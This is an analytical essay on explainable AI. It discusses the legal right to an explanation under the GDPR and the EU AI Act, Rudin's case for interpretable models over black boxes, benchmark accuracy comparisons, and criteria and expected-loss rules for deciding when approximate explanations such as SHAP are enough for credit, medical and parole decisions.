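For years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15 entitled people to an explanation of a decision about them or only to a general description of the system. The Court settled this in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles *actually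 applied* to her data to reach the result.

The Court also ruled that a company cannot comply by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. An authority with that access could check an explanation against the model, which the customer could not do.

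The GDPR therefore requires an explanation, and the words "actually applied" mean that it must match what happened. Whether an approximate attribution can do that is debatable. A defender of SHAP would say that the Court wanted a short, intelligible explanation, which has to leave things out, and that a ranked list shows which data counted and roughly how much. A critic would answer that SHAP compares the customer with background data that played no part in the decision, and that the result describes this comparison more than the procedure.

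The critic has the stronger argument when the customer gets only SHAP values, because they don't measure the effect of changing her data, which is the Court's own example. A counterfactual does measure it. Telling the German applicant that 1,382 would have succeeded where 1,344 failed would be intelligible and true. But it would be weak evidence that the refusal was wrong, for the reasons Freiesleben and colleagues give in their levels of contestability, so a company could follow the Court's suggestion without helping the customer much to contest the decision.

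### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 reaches decisions that the GDPR misses, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision. Someone can ask for an explanation if three things are true:

- The organisation using the system based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person.
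- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III of the EU AI Act includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, recruiting staff, grading students, deciding on public benefits, and some uses in policing, migration and the courts. The entry on credit excludes fraud detection. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. It doesn't cover most diagnostic software, which the Act classifies as high-risk through the rules on medical devices instead. A patient whose doctor relied on a misleading heatmap therefore generally has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

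Article 86 entitles the person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A list of SHAP values cannot explain the system's role, because it doesn't show whether an official followed the score, adjusted it or ignored it. It is less clear whether SHAP values could help explain the main elements. On a narrow reading, these are the facts and grounds that the organisation relied on, which it could state without describing the inside of the model. On a broader reading, they include whatever drove the model's output, so an attribution might supply part of the answer. The article has no equivalent of "actually applied", though it is hard to see how a false explanation could be meaningful.

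The start date of Article 86 is also uncertain. Under the Act's original timetable, it applied from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the main rules for Annex III systems until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The proposal postpones the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the proposal does not delay the right to an explanation. But the article that defines a high-risk system is in the postponed part. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that definition applies, so Article 86 would not cover any system before then.

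The literal reading would also have an odd result. The duty on developers to supply the information users need to interpret a system's output is in the postponed part too, so a bank could have to explain a decision to its customers before its supplier had to give it the information to do so. Anyone relying on Article 86 should check the current text of Article 113, which sets the dates. A borrower refused by an automated score can more safely rely on the GDPR, which already applies, and Article 86 in any case applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right.

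## Should consequential decisions use interpretable models instead?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for consequential decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, because an interpretable model provides its own explanation. Credit, data-protection and AI laws let an organisation use a black box as long as it can explain the results. Rudin thinks this is the wrong requirement and suggests two possible legal duties. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

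### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched everything the black box computes, the explanation would itself be a model and nobody would need the black box. An explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore sometimes differ from what the black box computes.

This is true of explanations that imitate the model, such as LIME's linear fit. It is a weaker objection to explanations that make a limited but true claim. The refused German borrower would have got her loan if she had asked for 1,382, and that statement is exactly right without replacing the bank's model. Rudin objects that many such explanations leave out too much. In one of her examples, heatmaps of the same photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical. They show which parts of the picture mattered, but not how the network used them.

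She also argues that if explanations are right 90% of the time, 1,000 out of 10,000 defendants would get a wrong one. If "wrong" means that the explanation model and the black box give different predictions, anyone who has both predictions can spot those cases. It is much harder to spot an explanation model that matches the black box's prediction but calculates it differently.

Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race still helped predict the scores after accounting for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

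Suppose a model predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and that 60 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants are above that threshold. A summary that predicts an arrest for every Black defendant and no white defendant agrees with the model in 140 of the 200 cases, although the model never uses race.

Rudin would call this a summary of predictions instead of an explanation, which is sensible. The summary can still matter because it shows that the model flags Black defendants three times as often, which a court should know whatever the cause. ProPublica also reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones, and that finding does not depend on the linear model.

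The rest of the argument concerns accuracy. Many people assume that an organisation must give up accuracy to get an interpretable model, and Rudin calls this a myth. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the following list has similar error rates:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
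3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point.

Clerks are also less likely to make a mistake when filling in a short list. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires will contain an error, compared with 3% of three-item forms. A judge can see that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and so knows to consider it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

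The rule list shows that courts don't need to buy a secret formula, but it doesn't show that simple rules can match a complex machine-learning model trained on the same data. COMPAS is secret but may not be complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

Rudin expects simple models to do well elsewhere because of predictive multiplicity. If the data allow many different models to be about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. She presents this as a hypothesis, and researchers have since tested simple models against complex ones on hundreds of datasets.

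### Accuracy on tables

When Rudin wrote, the main rivals to interpretable models on tables were neural networks and boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small decision trees. Her claim holds up fairly well against boosted trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared models on 24 real datasets by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine, the additive model used in the heart-attack audit, averaged 0.908, while two boosted-tree packages averaged 0.908 and 0.909 and three more compact interpretable methods averaged 0.898 to 0.900. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the explainable boosting machine ranked above boosted trees on a collection of regression datasets.

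In the heart-attack audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, ten models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks had AUCs within 0.0045 of one another after the researchers removed two features that leaked the outcome. Those features had raised every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models.

But interpretable models now have stronger rivals. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train in advance on a vast number of tables, many of them synthetic. A user gives it the labelled rows of a new table, and it predicts the missing labels without further training. TabArena, a public leaderboard, compares such models with older methods on 51 datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings of 99 methods, including these:

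| Method | Elo rating | Average room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo ratings reflect how often one method beats another. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. By that formula, the explainable boosting machine would lose to CatBoost on about 70% of datasets and to Kumo-Tabular on about 98%. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the top ten at the time was either a foundation model or a highly optimised automated machine learning system.

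The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average, than the error of the method in that row. This matters more to someone choosing a model, because a method can win often by tiny margins. On average, the best method's error was about a fifth lower than the explainable boosting machine's. On a yes/no task where the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.90, a fifth less error would mean an AUC of 0.92.

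Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared accuracy directly on four collections of datasets:

| Collection | Best foundation model | CatBoost | Explainable boosting machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69 datasets) | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
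| TALENT (181) | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

The explainable boosting machine trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. A three-point gap would mean 300 more wrong decisions among 10,000 applicants. Every model had at most 1,600 training rows, which may favour foundation models, since they draw on what they learned in advance. In the heart-attack audit, which had more than 265,000 training rows, a foundation model led the explainable boosting machine by only 0.001 AUC.

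Rudin is right that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability isn't *necessary*, and on many tabular datasets there is little or none. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, overstates the trade-off when it describes the two as generally moving in opposite directions. But an organisation with a new dataset can no longer assume that an interpretable model will be as accurate as a less interpretable one, especially if the dataset is small.

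How much accuracy an interpretable model will lose is also hard to predict. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy where the answer depends on many features in combination, but nobody can tell from the column headings whether it does. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes/no predictions, no method was consistently best, and measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably indicate which would perform best. An organisation therefore has to try several, which is roughly what Rudin's weaker duty would require.

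Rudin also objects that the benchmarks hold the data fixed. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the data and starting again. This is a good reason to build an interpretable model, but not necessarily to use it for the final decisions. A team could use one to clean the data and then train a black box on the corrected data.

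### Models that are interpretable only at the last step

Some researchers try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making the final calculation visible. Eisenberg and colleagues first fit one linear model to the whole table. For each new case, they use a foundation model to find up to 400 similar rows and fit a small linear correction to those rows. The features' contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score. The method comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of the best foundation model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a model that predicts a weighted average of the training labels and shows the weights. This model's accuracy is within 0.2% of the original model's on 55 datasets.

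These contributions and weights are part of the actual prediction, so they avoid Rudin's objection that an explanation may match the model's output but calculate it differently. However, an opaque network still chooses the similar rows or sets the weights. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction by changing which rows or weights the network chooses. For example, a refused applicant could see a coefficient of zero for income even though a different income would have changed the rows chosen and led to approval.

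### Images and text

Pixels and words are harder because a single pixel means nothing, so a short list of pixels explains nothing. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision. Her alternative is a network that compares parts of a picture with examples:

1. During training, the network picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the typical head of a blue jay.
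2. It also learns how to measure the similarity between image parts.
3. Given a new picture, it finds the parts that most resemble its prototypes.
4. It adds up the weighted similarities for each species, and the highest total decides.

Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But a deep network computes the similarity, so a person can see that two patches matched but not why. The ultrasound model that estimated the age of a pregnancy works similarly, and showing clinicians the matching parts did not clearly help them.

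No model that people can follow step by step handles open-ended text nearly as well as a large language model, which can have hundreds of billions of connections. Open-ended text is therefore the clearest case for using a black box. But the model's performance is no reason to trust the attributions that tools such as LIME and SHAP produce for it.

In some cases an organisation can limit the black box to one step. A benefits agency could use a language model to pull dates and amounts out of a claimant's letters, let the claimant check them, and apply published rules to the result. Rudin's grid project also turned free-text repair records into meaningful features, and its most accurate models were simple. This approach doesn't work when the judgement depends directly on the image or text, as in reading a scan.

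### The asthma rule

The pneumonia study shows how an interpretable model can reveal patterns that would stay hidden in a neural network. In the 1990s, researchers compared several models for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The team decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

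Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model that was about as accurate as the black-box models they tested. Its curves showed the asthma pattern and a similar one for heart disease. Doctors could recognise both as effects of treatment, and the team could remove or redraw a curve before anyone used the model.

SHAP might have revealed the asthma pattern too. But with the additive model, a doctor can read every curve, including those for features nobody suspected, and be sure that the model uses those curves. The additive model is also easier to edit, although deleting a curve does not always remove the pattern. In the heart-attack audit, the share of heart attacks caught at a single screening threshold was about 13 percentage points lower among women than among men. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four points, because other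 features acted as proxies for sex.

### Useful falsehoods

The best defence of post-hoc explanations comes from the philosophy of science. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as if they never interacted. The law is still accurate enough under many conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better. Biologists explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with a model in which the population is infinite and bats reproduce asexually. Leaving out the complications lets them see how returning favours pays off.

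LIME's linear fit could work in the same way as the gas law. It is simple enough to follow, leaves out features that barely matter near the case, and picks out the pattern a person wants to know about from the many others in the network. So an explanation can help people understand a black box even if it is imperfect and computes something different. Rudin's points about fidelity also apply to the gas law, which people still find useful.

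This refutes the claim that an approximation can never explain anything, but it does not show that LIME and SHAP explain much in practice. Physicists have tested the gas law and know that it fails at high pressures and low temperatures. Someone who receives a LIME explanation rarely knows how well the line fits, and in the census experiment it often fitted poorly. Physicists also agree that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, whereas two attribution methods can disagree about whether a bankruptcy helped or hurt an applicant. The gas law is respected because it successfully predicts new cases, which SHAP failed to do in the experiments on small changes to features.

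The defence also doesn't justify choosing a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. It helps only an organisation that already has a good reason to use a black box.

### Testing instead of explaining

Other critics of Rudin's position defend black-box models without defending explanations of them. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and scientists still do not fully understand how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories about the body have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. On this view, reliable evidence that patients do better is what matters.

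In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticized heatmaps and attributions in medical AI as strongly as Rudin does, because a doctor still has to guess what a highlighted area means. But they conclude that hospitals should validate black boxes thoroughly on many kinds of patients, rather than replace them with interpretable models as Rudin recommends.

The evidence from X-rays partly supports them. Tests at other hospitals exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 models, while people who looked at explanations often missed faults or failed to act on them. Rudin mentions a neural network that used the word "portable" on X-rays to help predict pneumonia, and writes that this "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable or even an explained model. That claim is too confident, given how many data scientists explained away the spike at age 38.

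The asthma rule shows the weakness of relying on validation alone. A model that rates asthma patients as low-risk would score well on past records from any hospital that treats them aggressively, even one that supplied no training data. A doctor can find this mistake by reading one curve in an interpretable model. Otherwise, it would appear only once doctors acted on the model's scores, as they would in a trial, and patients could die before anyone stopped using the model.

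A refused applicant also can't tell from a model's good average performance whether her own record contains an error. An interpretable model needs validation as much as a black box does, so the argument supports using a black box only if validation shows it is better.

### When a readable model misleads

People can trust an interpretable model too much. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran large experiments in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who saw a transparent model with only two features could predict its outputs better, but they did not follow it more closely when it was right. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see its workings were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

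A model can also be interpretable in principle but too large to read. On real datasets, the explainable boosting machines Krishnamoorthy tested averaged 2,278 table entries, more than the 1,674 leaves of one of the boosted-tree models. Plotting the entries as curves makes them much easier to read than separate leaves, but few people would examine them all. The three compact methods had 133 to 140 parts each and lost about 0.01 AUC.

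Interpretable models also do not remove predictive multiplicity. Small changes in the training data can produce a very different decision tree of equal accuracy. Rudin regards this as an advantage, because experts can pick the tree that makes most sense to them. A defendant might not see it as an advantage if one tree rates him as dangerous and another as safe, although his lawyer could read both trees.

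### What evidence would settle the dispute?

Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might require a complete black box, but writes that she has not encountered one in health care, criminal justice, energy or finance. She would probably change her mind only if a black box still performed meaningfully better after experts had made a serious attempt at an interpretable model, including cleaning the data. The tabular benchmarks don't quite test this, because they run each method on fixed data without an expert to question it. Their results are still strong enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that an interpretable model will perform just as well.

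People who put validation first should reconsider if black-box models pass careful trials and then harm people through patterns that an interpretable model would have made obvious. Defenders of post-hoc explanations have to show that people who see the explanations can better predict what the model will do in new cases, or better catch its mistakes, than people who see only its outputs.

One experiment could test all three positions. Doctors would treat comparable patients with the help of an interpretable model, a black box alone, or the same black box with explanations. Researchers would then compare how many of the model's mistakes the doctors caught, how often they overruled correct advice, and how the patients fared. Doctors using a less accurate model could make fewer wrong decisions if they caught more of its mistakes and overruled no more of its correct advice. For example, nine mistakes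 remain if a black box is wrong about 10 patients in 100 and doctors catch one, but eight remain if an interpretable model is wrong about 13 and doctors catch five.

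## When is an approximate explanation an inadequate basis for a decision?

An organisation usually has to choose its tools before anyone has run such a trial, so it needs another way to judge whether an approximate explanation is good enough for a particular decision. The answer depends on the use as much as on the method, because the same SHAP chart can be good enough for an engineer and far too weak for a parole board. Seven criteria can help with this judgement. Some come from named sources, and the others are inferences from the evidence on debugging, alerts, medical advice and appeals.

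### Does the method answer the question?

The first criterion is which specific questions a method can answer. Bordt and colleagues, who treat explanations as statistics, recommend asking this instead of whether the method's output counts as an "explanation". Even an interpretable model answers only some questions. A doctor can read from an additive model's curves how a prediction would change if one input changed, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use, because that also depends on who the patients are.

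Some researchers argue that people should use a direct measure where one exists, instead of inferring the answer from a general-purpose explanation. A zero attribution for sex, for example, does not show that a lender's model treats women fairly, since other features can act as proxies for sex. Comparing the model's error rates for women and men is a more direct test.

| Question | Suitable evidence |
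|---|---|
| What separates this score from the average score? | SHAP values, with the background data stated |
| What change to the input would have reversed the decision? | A counterfactual |
| Does the model miss more heart attacks among women than among men? | Error rates for each sex |
| Will the model work at another hospital? | A test at that hospital |
| Would lowering this patient's blood pressure help? | A clinical trial or other causal evidence |

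A defender could reply that SHAP has a better claim than its rivals to measure "importance". Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue that a formula captures an everyday idea. One is to show that several independent definitions of the idea are equivalent, as happened in the 1930s with definitions of what a procedure can compute. Feature attribution fails that test because its methods disagree. The other is to list the properties any good definition must have and prove that only one formula has them all.

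Lundberg and Lee's proof about SHAP is relevant only if the decision requires the properties they chose. A doctor who wants to know whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would help doesn't need feature contributions that add up to the model's output. If a method doesn't provide the information a decision requires, it is an inadequate basis for that decision, even when the stakes are low and the explanation closely matches the model.

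### What would a wrong explanation change?

The fraud experiments suggest a second criterion, whether the decision would change if the explanation were wrong. The retailer's analysts made similar decisions with real and sham explanations, so there was little sign that the explanations' accuracy mattered. For the same reason, a retailer in that position can't cite the explanations as a safeguard.

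A hospital could test whether explanations influence doctors' decisions by giving two groups the same old cases, one with the genuine explanations and the other with deliberately altered ones. If the groups decide differently, the explanations' accuracy matters.

In that case, someone should be able to check the explanation before anyone acts on it. This third criterion is an inference from the engineers who queried their models and the people who checked highlighted paths through mazes. Running SHAP again is a poor check because it can repeat the same mistake. A useful check depends on what the explanation claims:

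- If it claims that a hospital tag drives the diagnosis, an engineer can remove the tag and rerun the model.
- If it claims that six missed payments lowered a score, the applicant can look at the payment record.
- If someone reads it as evidence that asthma protects pneumonia patients, only evidence from outside the model can settle the matter.

### How serious is a mistake?

The fourth criterion is the size of the loss, including who bears it and how reversible it is. In the philosophy of science, Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin needs much stronger evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

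Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, stresses that the stakes are not evidence. People need better evidence that a SHAP value is accurate before they rely on it in a decision about someone's liberty, even though the stakes do not make the value less accurate.

A data team can report how well a LIME explanation fits the model and let a doctor decide whether the fit is good enough. So the objection that data teams should only report numbers, and leave value judgements to whoever uses them, is partly right. Douglas attributes a similar view of science to the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who argued that the people applying a theory should weigh the practical consequences of error.

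Douglas replies that scientists also take risks earlier, when they choose methods and decide which data to accept, and that the people who later make the decision never see those choices. Similarly, a loan officer who sees three reasons from SHAP for a low score doesn't see that different background data would have produced different reasons. Someone who understands the consequences for applicants therefore has to help choose SHAP's settings.

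Douglas also explains why telling people to be more or less suspicious is a poor remedy. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer in animals, a stricter standard of proof produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Likewise, a doctor who overrules a model whenever its heatmap looks odd will reject good advice as well as bad, so she needs better evidence about the patient.

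### Who chose the explanation, and has anyone tested it?

The fifth criterion is whether whoever provides the explanation gains from a particular answer. It comes from work by Bordt, Finck and colleagues on adversarial settings, which showed how much freedom a company has to choose a convenient explanation. A company can reduce the problem by fixing the method, settings and background data before it sees the cases, and by letting an independent examiner query the model. An engineer debugging her own model needs fewer of these precautions because she usually wants to find the fault.

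The sixth question is whether anyone has measured both fidelity and benefit to users in this particular use. It is an inference from the experiments, in which people often liked or trusted explanations that did not help them decide. Both measurements are needed because an explanation can match the model closely and still be useless to a nurse. A test should include enough cases where the model is wrong and involve the staff who will use the explanations, working under their usual time pressure.

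Bordt and colleagues add that the reader's training matters. Universities teach students how to interpret p-values, and SHAP values are at least as complicated. They think most of these tools will mainly help experts, although people without special training can understand counterfactuals. A method that worked for a bank's data scientists may therefore need a new test before the bank sends its output to customers.

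The last criterion, which comes mainly from Rudin, is whether better evidence or an interpretable model is available. Relying on a weak explanation is harder to justify when a phone call would settle the question or a short scorecard performs as well as the black box. If neither is available, the explanation is still weak, and the organisation may have to base the decision on something else.

### A rule for checking further

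Ordinary expected-loss reasoning turns several of these criteria into a simple rule. Check further when

m × L × (1 − r) > c

Here m is the chance that relying on the explanation causes a wrong decision, L is the loss from that decision, r is the recoverable share of that loss, and c is the cost of checking. The chance m is lower than the chance that the explanation is misleading. If 40% of explanations are misleading and a quarter of those cause a wrong decision, m is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

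The following two cases are illustrative, with invented figures.

| | Held card payment | Refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong decision, m | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss, L | £20 | £5,000 |
| Recoverable share, r | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss after recovery | £0.20 | £350 |
| Cost of checking, c | £3 | £50 |
| Check further? | No | Yes |

The shop should not pay someone £3 to investigate each held payment, because even if every hold were wrong, the average unrecovered loss would be only £2. But an automatic text asking the cardholder to confirm the payment might cost 5p, so it would be worth sending.

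For the loan, checking is worth the cost whenever m is above 50 ÷ (5,000 × 0.7), or about 1.4%. The lender doesn't need to know whether m is 5% or 15%, because checking is worth the cost at either value.

The rule assumes that a check catches every mistake. If it catches only a share s of them, the left side becomes s × m × L × (1 − r). With the figures above, a £50 check of a refused loan is worthwhile if it catches more than one mistake in seven.

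Whether the £50 check is worth making also depends on whose losses the lender counts. Most of the £5,000 loss falls on the applicant. If the lender counted only its own lost profit, say £400 with none of it recoverable, its expected loss would be £40 and it would skip the check. A rule meant to protect applicants therefore has to include their losses.

Some checks cover many decisions at once. If a payment company holds a million payments a year, an expected loss of £0.20 on each adds up to £200,000. A £50,000 audit of the whole system would be worth its cost if it prevented more than a quarter of that loss, even though reviewing each payment individually would not be.

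The rule helps decide whether checking an explanation is worth the cost, but it doesn't override anyone's rights. A lender that must give accurate reasons for a refusal must still check them even when the expected loss is small.

### Why the rule is weakest where it matters most

People rarely know m, and it is hardest to measure when the stakes are highest. A payment company makes thousands of similar decisions and often learns within days that a hold was wrong. A parole board makes far fewer decisions, and when it keeps someone in prison, it never finds out whether that person would have committed another crime if released.

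Suppose a hospital counts a wrongly caused death as an unrecoverable loss of £2 million, and checking a decision costs £100. The check is worthwhile if the chance that an unchecked decision causes such a death is above 1 in 20,000. To be 95% confident that the chance is lower than that, the hospital would need about 60,000 unchecked decisions in a row without such a death. Most studies of how clinicians use explanations of medical images involved ten people or fewer, which is far too few to show that the risk is low enough.

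Rudner, who compared the drug with the belt buckles, gives an extreme example from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. He wondered how sure its scientists had needed to be that the first detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously chosen a required level of confidence. They could not have estimated the probability of such a reaction from earlier detonations, because there had been none.

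Averages also hide rare, severe losses. Suppose that one wrongly held payment in 10,000 stops someone from buying urgent medicine and causes an irreversible loss worth £50,000, while the others cost £2 each after recovery. The average loss is about £7. With m at 0.1, the expected loss per payment is £0.70, so under the rule the company still wouldn't spend £3 on a check. But for the person who needs the medicine, the expected loss is £5,000. The company should look for such cases separately, for instance by giving customers a quick way to report that a payment is urgent.

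When nobody can estimate m, it is more useful to calculate the value above which checking is worthwhile and ask whether the evidence rules out a higher m. For the loan, the lender should check unless it can show that m is below 1.4%. Taken too far, this reasoning would justify endless checks, because a large enough loss makes almost any m intolerable. The estimate of c must therefore be honest and include any harm that the delay causes.

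### Keeping options open before an irreversible step

The recoverable share r captures only part of what is special about irreversible decisions, because it leaves out the value of being able to choose later with better information. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for the use of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A government that preserves a forest now can still clear it next year, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but if it clears the forest now, it loses the option to preserve it.

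Economists call the value of that flexibility "quasi-option value". The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the best choice available now. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, and it exists only if waiting can bring new information.

A medical decision works the same way. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of having a tumour, and the treatment is to remove an organ. Compared with no operation, surgery leaves a patient with a tumour 100 units better off and a patient without one 80 units worse off. A biopsy would show whether there is a tumour, but it would take a week, and the wait would leave a patient with a tumour 5 units worse off.

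| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 | 28 |
| Never operate | | 0 |
| Wait for the biopsy, then operate only if there is a tumour | 0.6 × 95 | 57 |

Waiting is worth 57 − 28 = 29 units more than operating now, even though operating is the better of the two choices available today. A SHAP chart of the patient's existing record could not replace the biopsy, because it contains no new evidence about the tumour. At most, it might show that the model used something irrelevant, which would be a reason to doubt the 60%.

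Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD gives the example of a cleared forest that may grow back with a different ecology. Decision-makers can often choose an option that is easier to reverse. A bank can hold a payment for an hour instead of closing the account, and a doctor can sometimes try a drug before surgery.

Option value can matter less than more basic estimates. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than working out what the forests were worth. Similarly, a hospital that has never estimated how much harm an unnecessary operation does should do that before estimating option value.

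### When waiting does the damage

Calling for more evidence is not automatically the cautious choice, because delay can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example of climate policy, acting early may commit money that can't be recovered, but waiting allows irreversible warming.

In the tumour example, suppose the disease moves so fast that a week's wait lowers the value of the outcome for a patient with a tumour by 60 units instead of 5. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 40 = 24, which is less than the 28 from operating immediately. Operating immediately is better whenever the delay lowers that patient's outcome by more than about 53 units.

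In emergency care, a poor explanation of a model's alert is often no reason to withhold treatment. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can kill within days and sometimes within hours, so a doctor who suspects it may do better to start antibiotics and investigate while they take effect. She can usually stop them if the tests come back negative. If her examination of the patient and the model's record in careful trials support treatment, she can act without using the explanation.

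Outside hospitals, the harm from delay is easier to overlook. A claimant may lose their home while an agency reviews a benefit payment, and a prisoner can't get back the months that a parole board spends on further checks. The same questions about loss and recovery therefore apply to waiting. When acting and waiting can both do irreversible harm, an organisation should prefer checks that are quick or that can run while a provisional decision is in force, such as paying the benefit until the review ends.

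### Five decisions

The table applies the criteria to five uses of an approximate feature attribution. The last column covers only the explanation, because other evidence can justify a decision even when the explanation is weak.

| Decision | Can anyone check in time? | Who can lose, and can anyone undo it? | Better evidence | Is the explanation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow up a debugging lead | Yes, by querying the model | The engineer loses an afternoon | Changed inputs, then retraining | Yes, to start a test, but not to declare the model sound |
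| Hold a small order as possible fraud | Often | The customer or the shop, and they can usually recover most of it | A reply from the cardholder | For ordering the queue, but not for closing an account |
| Refuse a loan | Usually | The applicant, who may lose a house to another buyer | Corrected records, test queries, an interpretable model | No |
| Choose a treatment | Depends on how urgent it is | The patient, sometimes permanently | Further tests, trial results | No |
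| Refuse or grant parole | The facts, yes, but not the prediction | The prisoner loses time, or a future victim suffers harm, and neither is reversible | Verified records, a hearing, a published scoring rule | No |

The debugging row applies when the engineer is investigating something suspicious. If she instead releases a medical model because its attributions look normal, patients bear the harm from any fault she missed.

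When a lender refuses a loan, attributions can still help it draft its reasons, but they can't show that the refusal was correct. The lender has time to let the applicant check her record.

Whether an approximate explanation is an adequate basis for a treatment decision depends partly on how easily the decision can be reversed. A doctor choosing between two similar creams can switch if the first fails. Surgery is harder to undo, and a chart of what influenced the model is a poor substitute for a scan or a second opinion.

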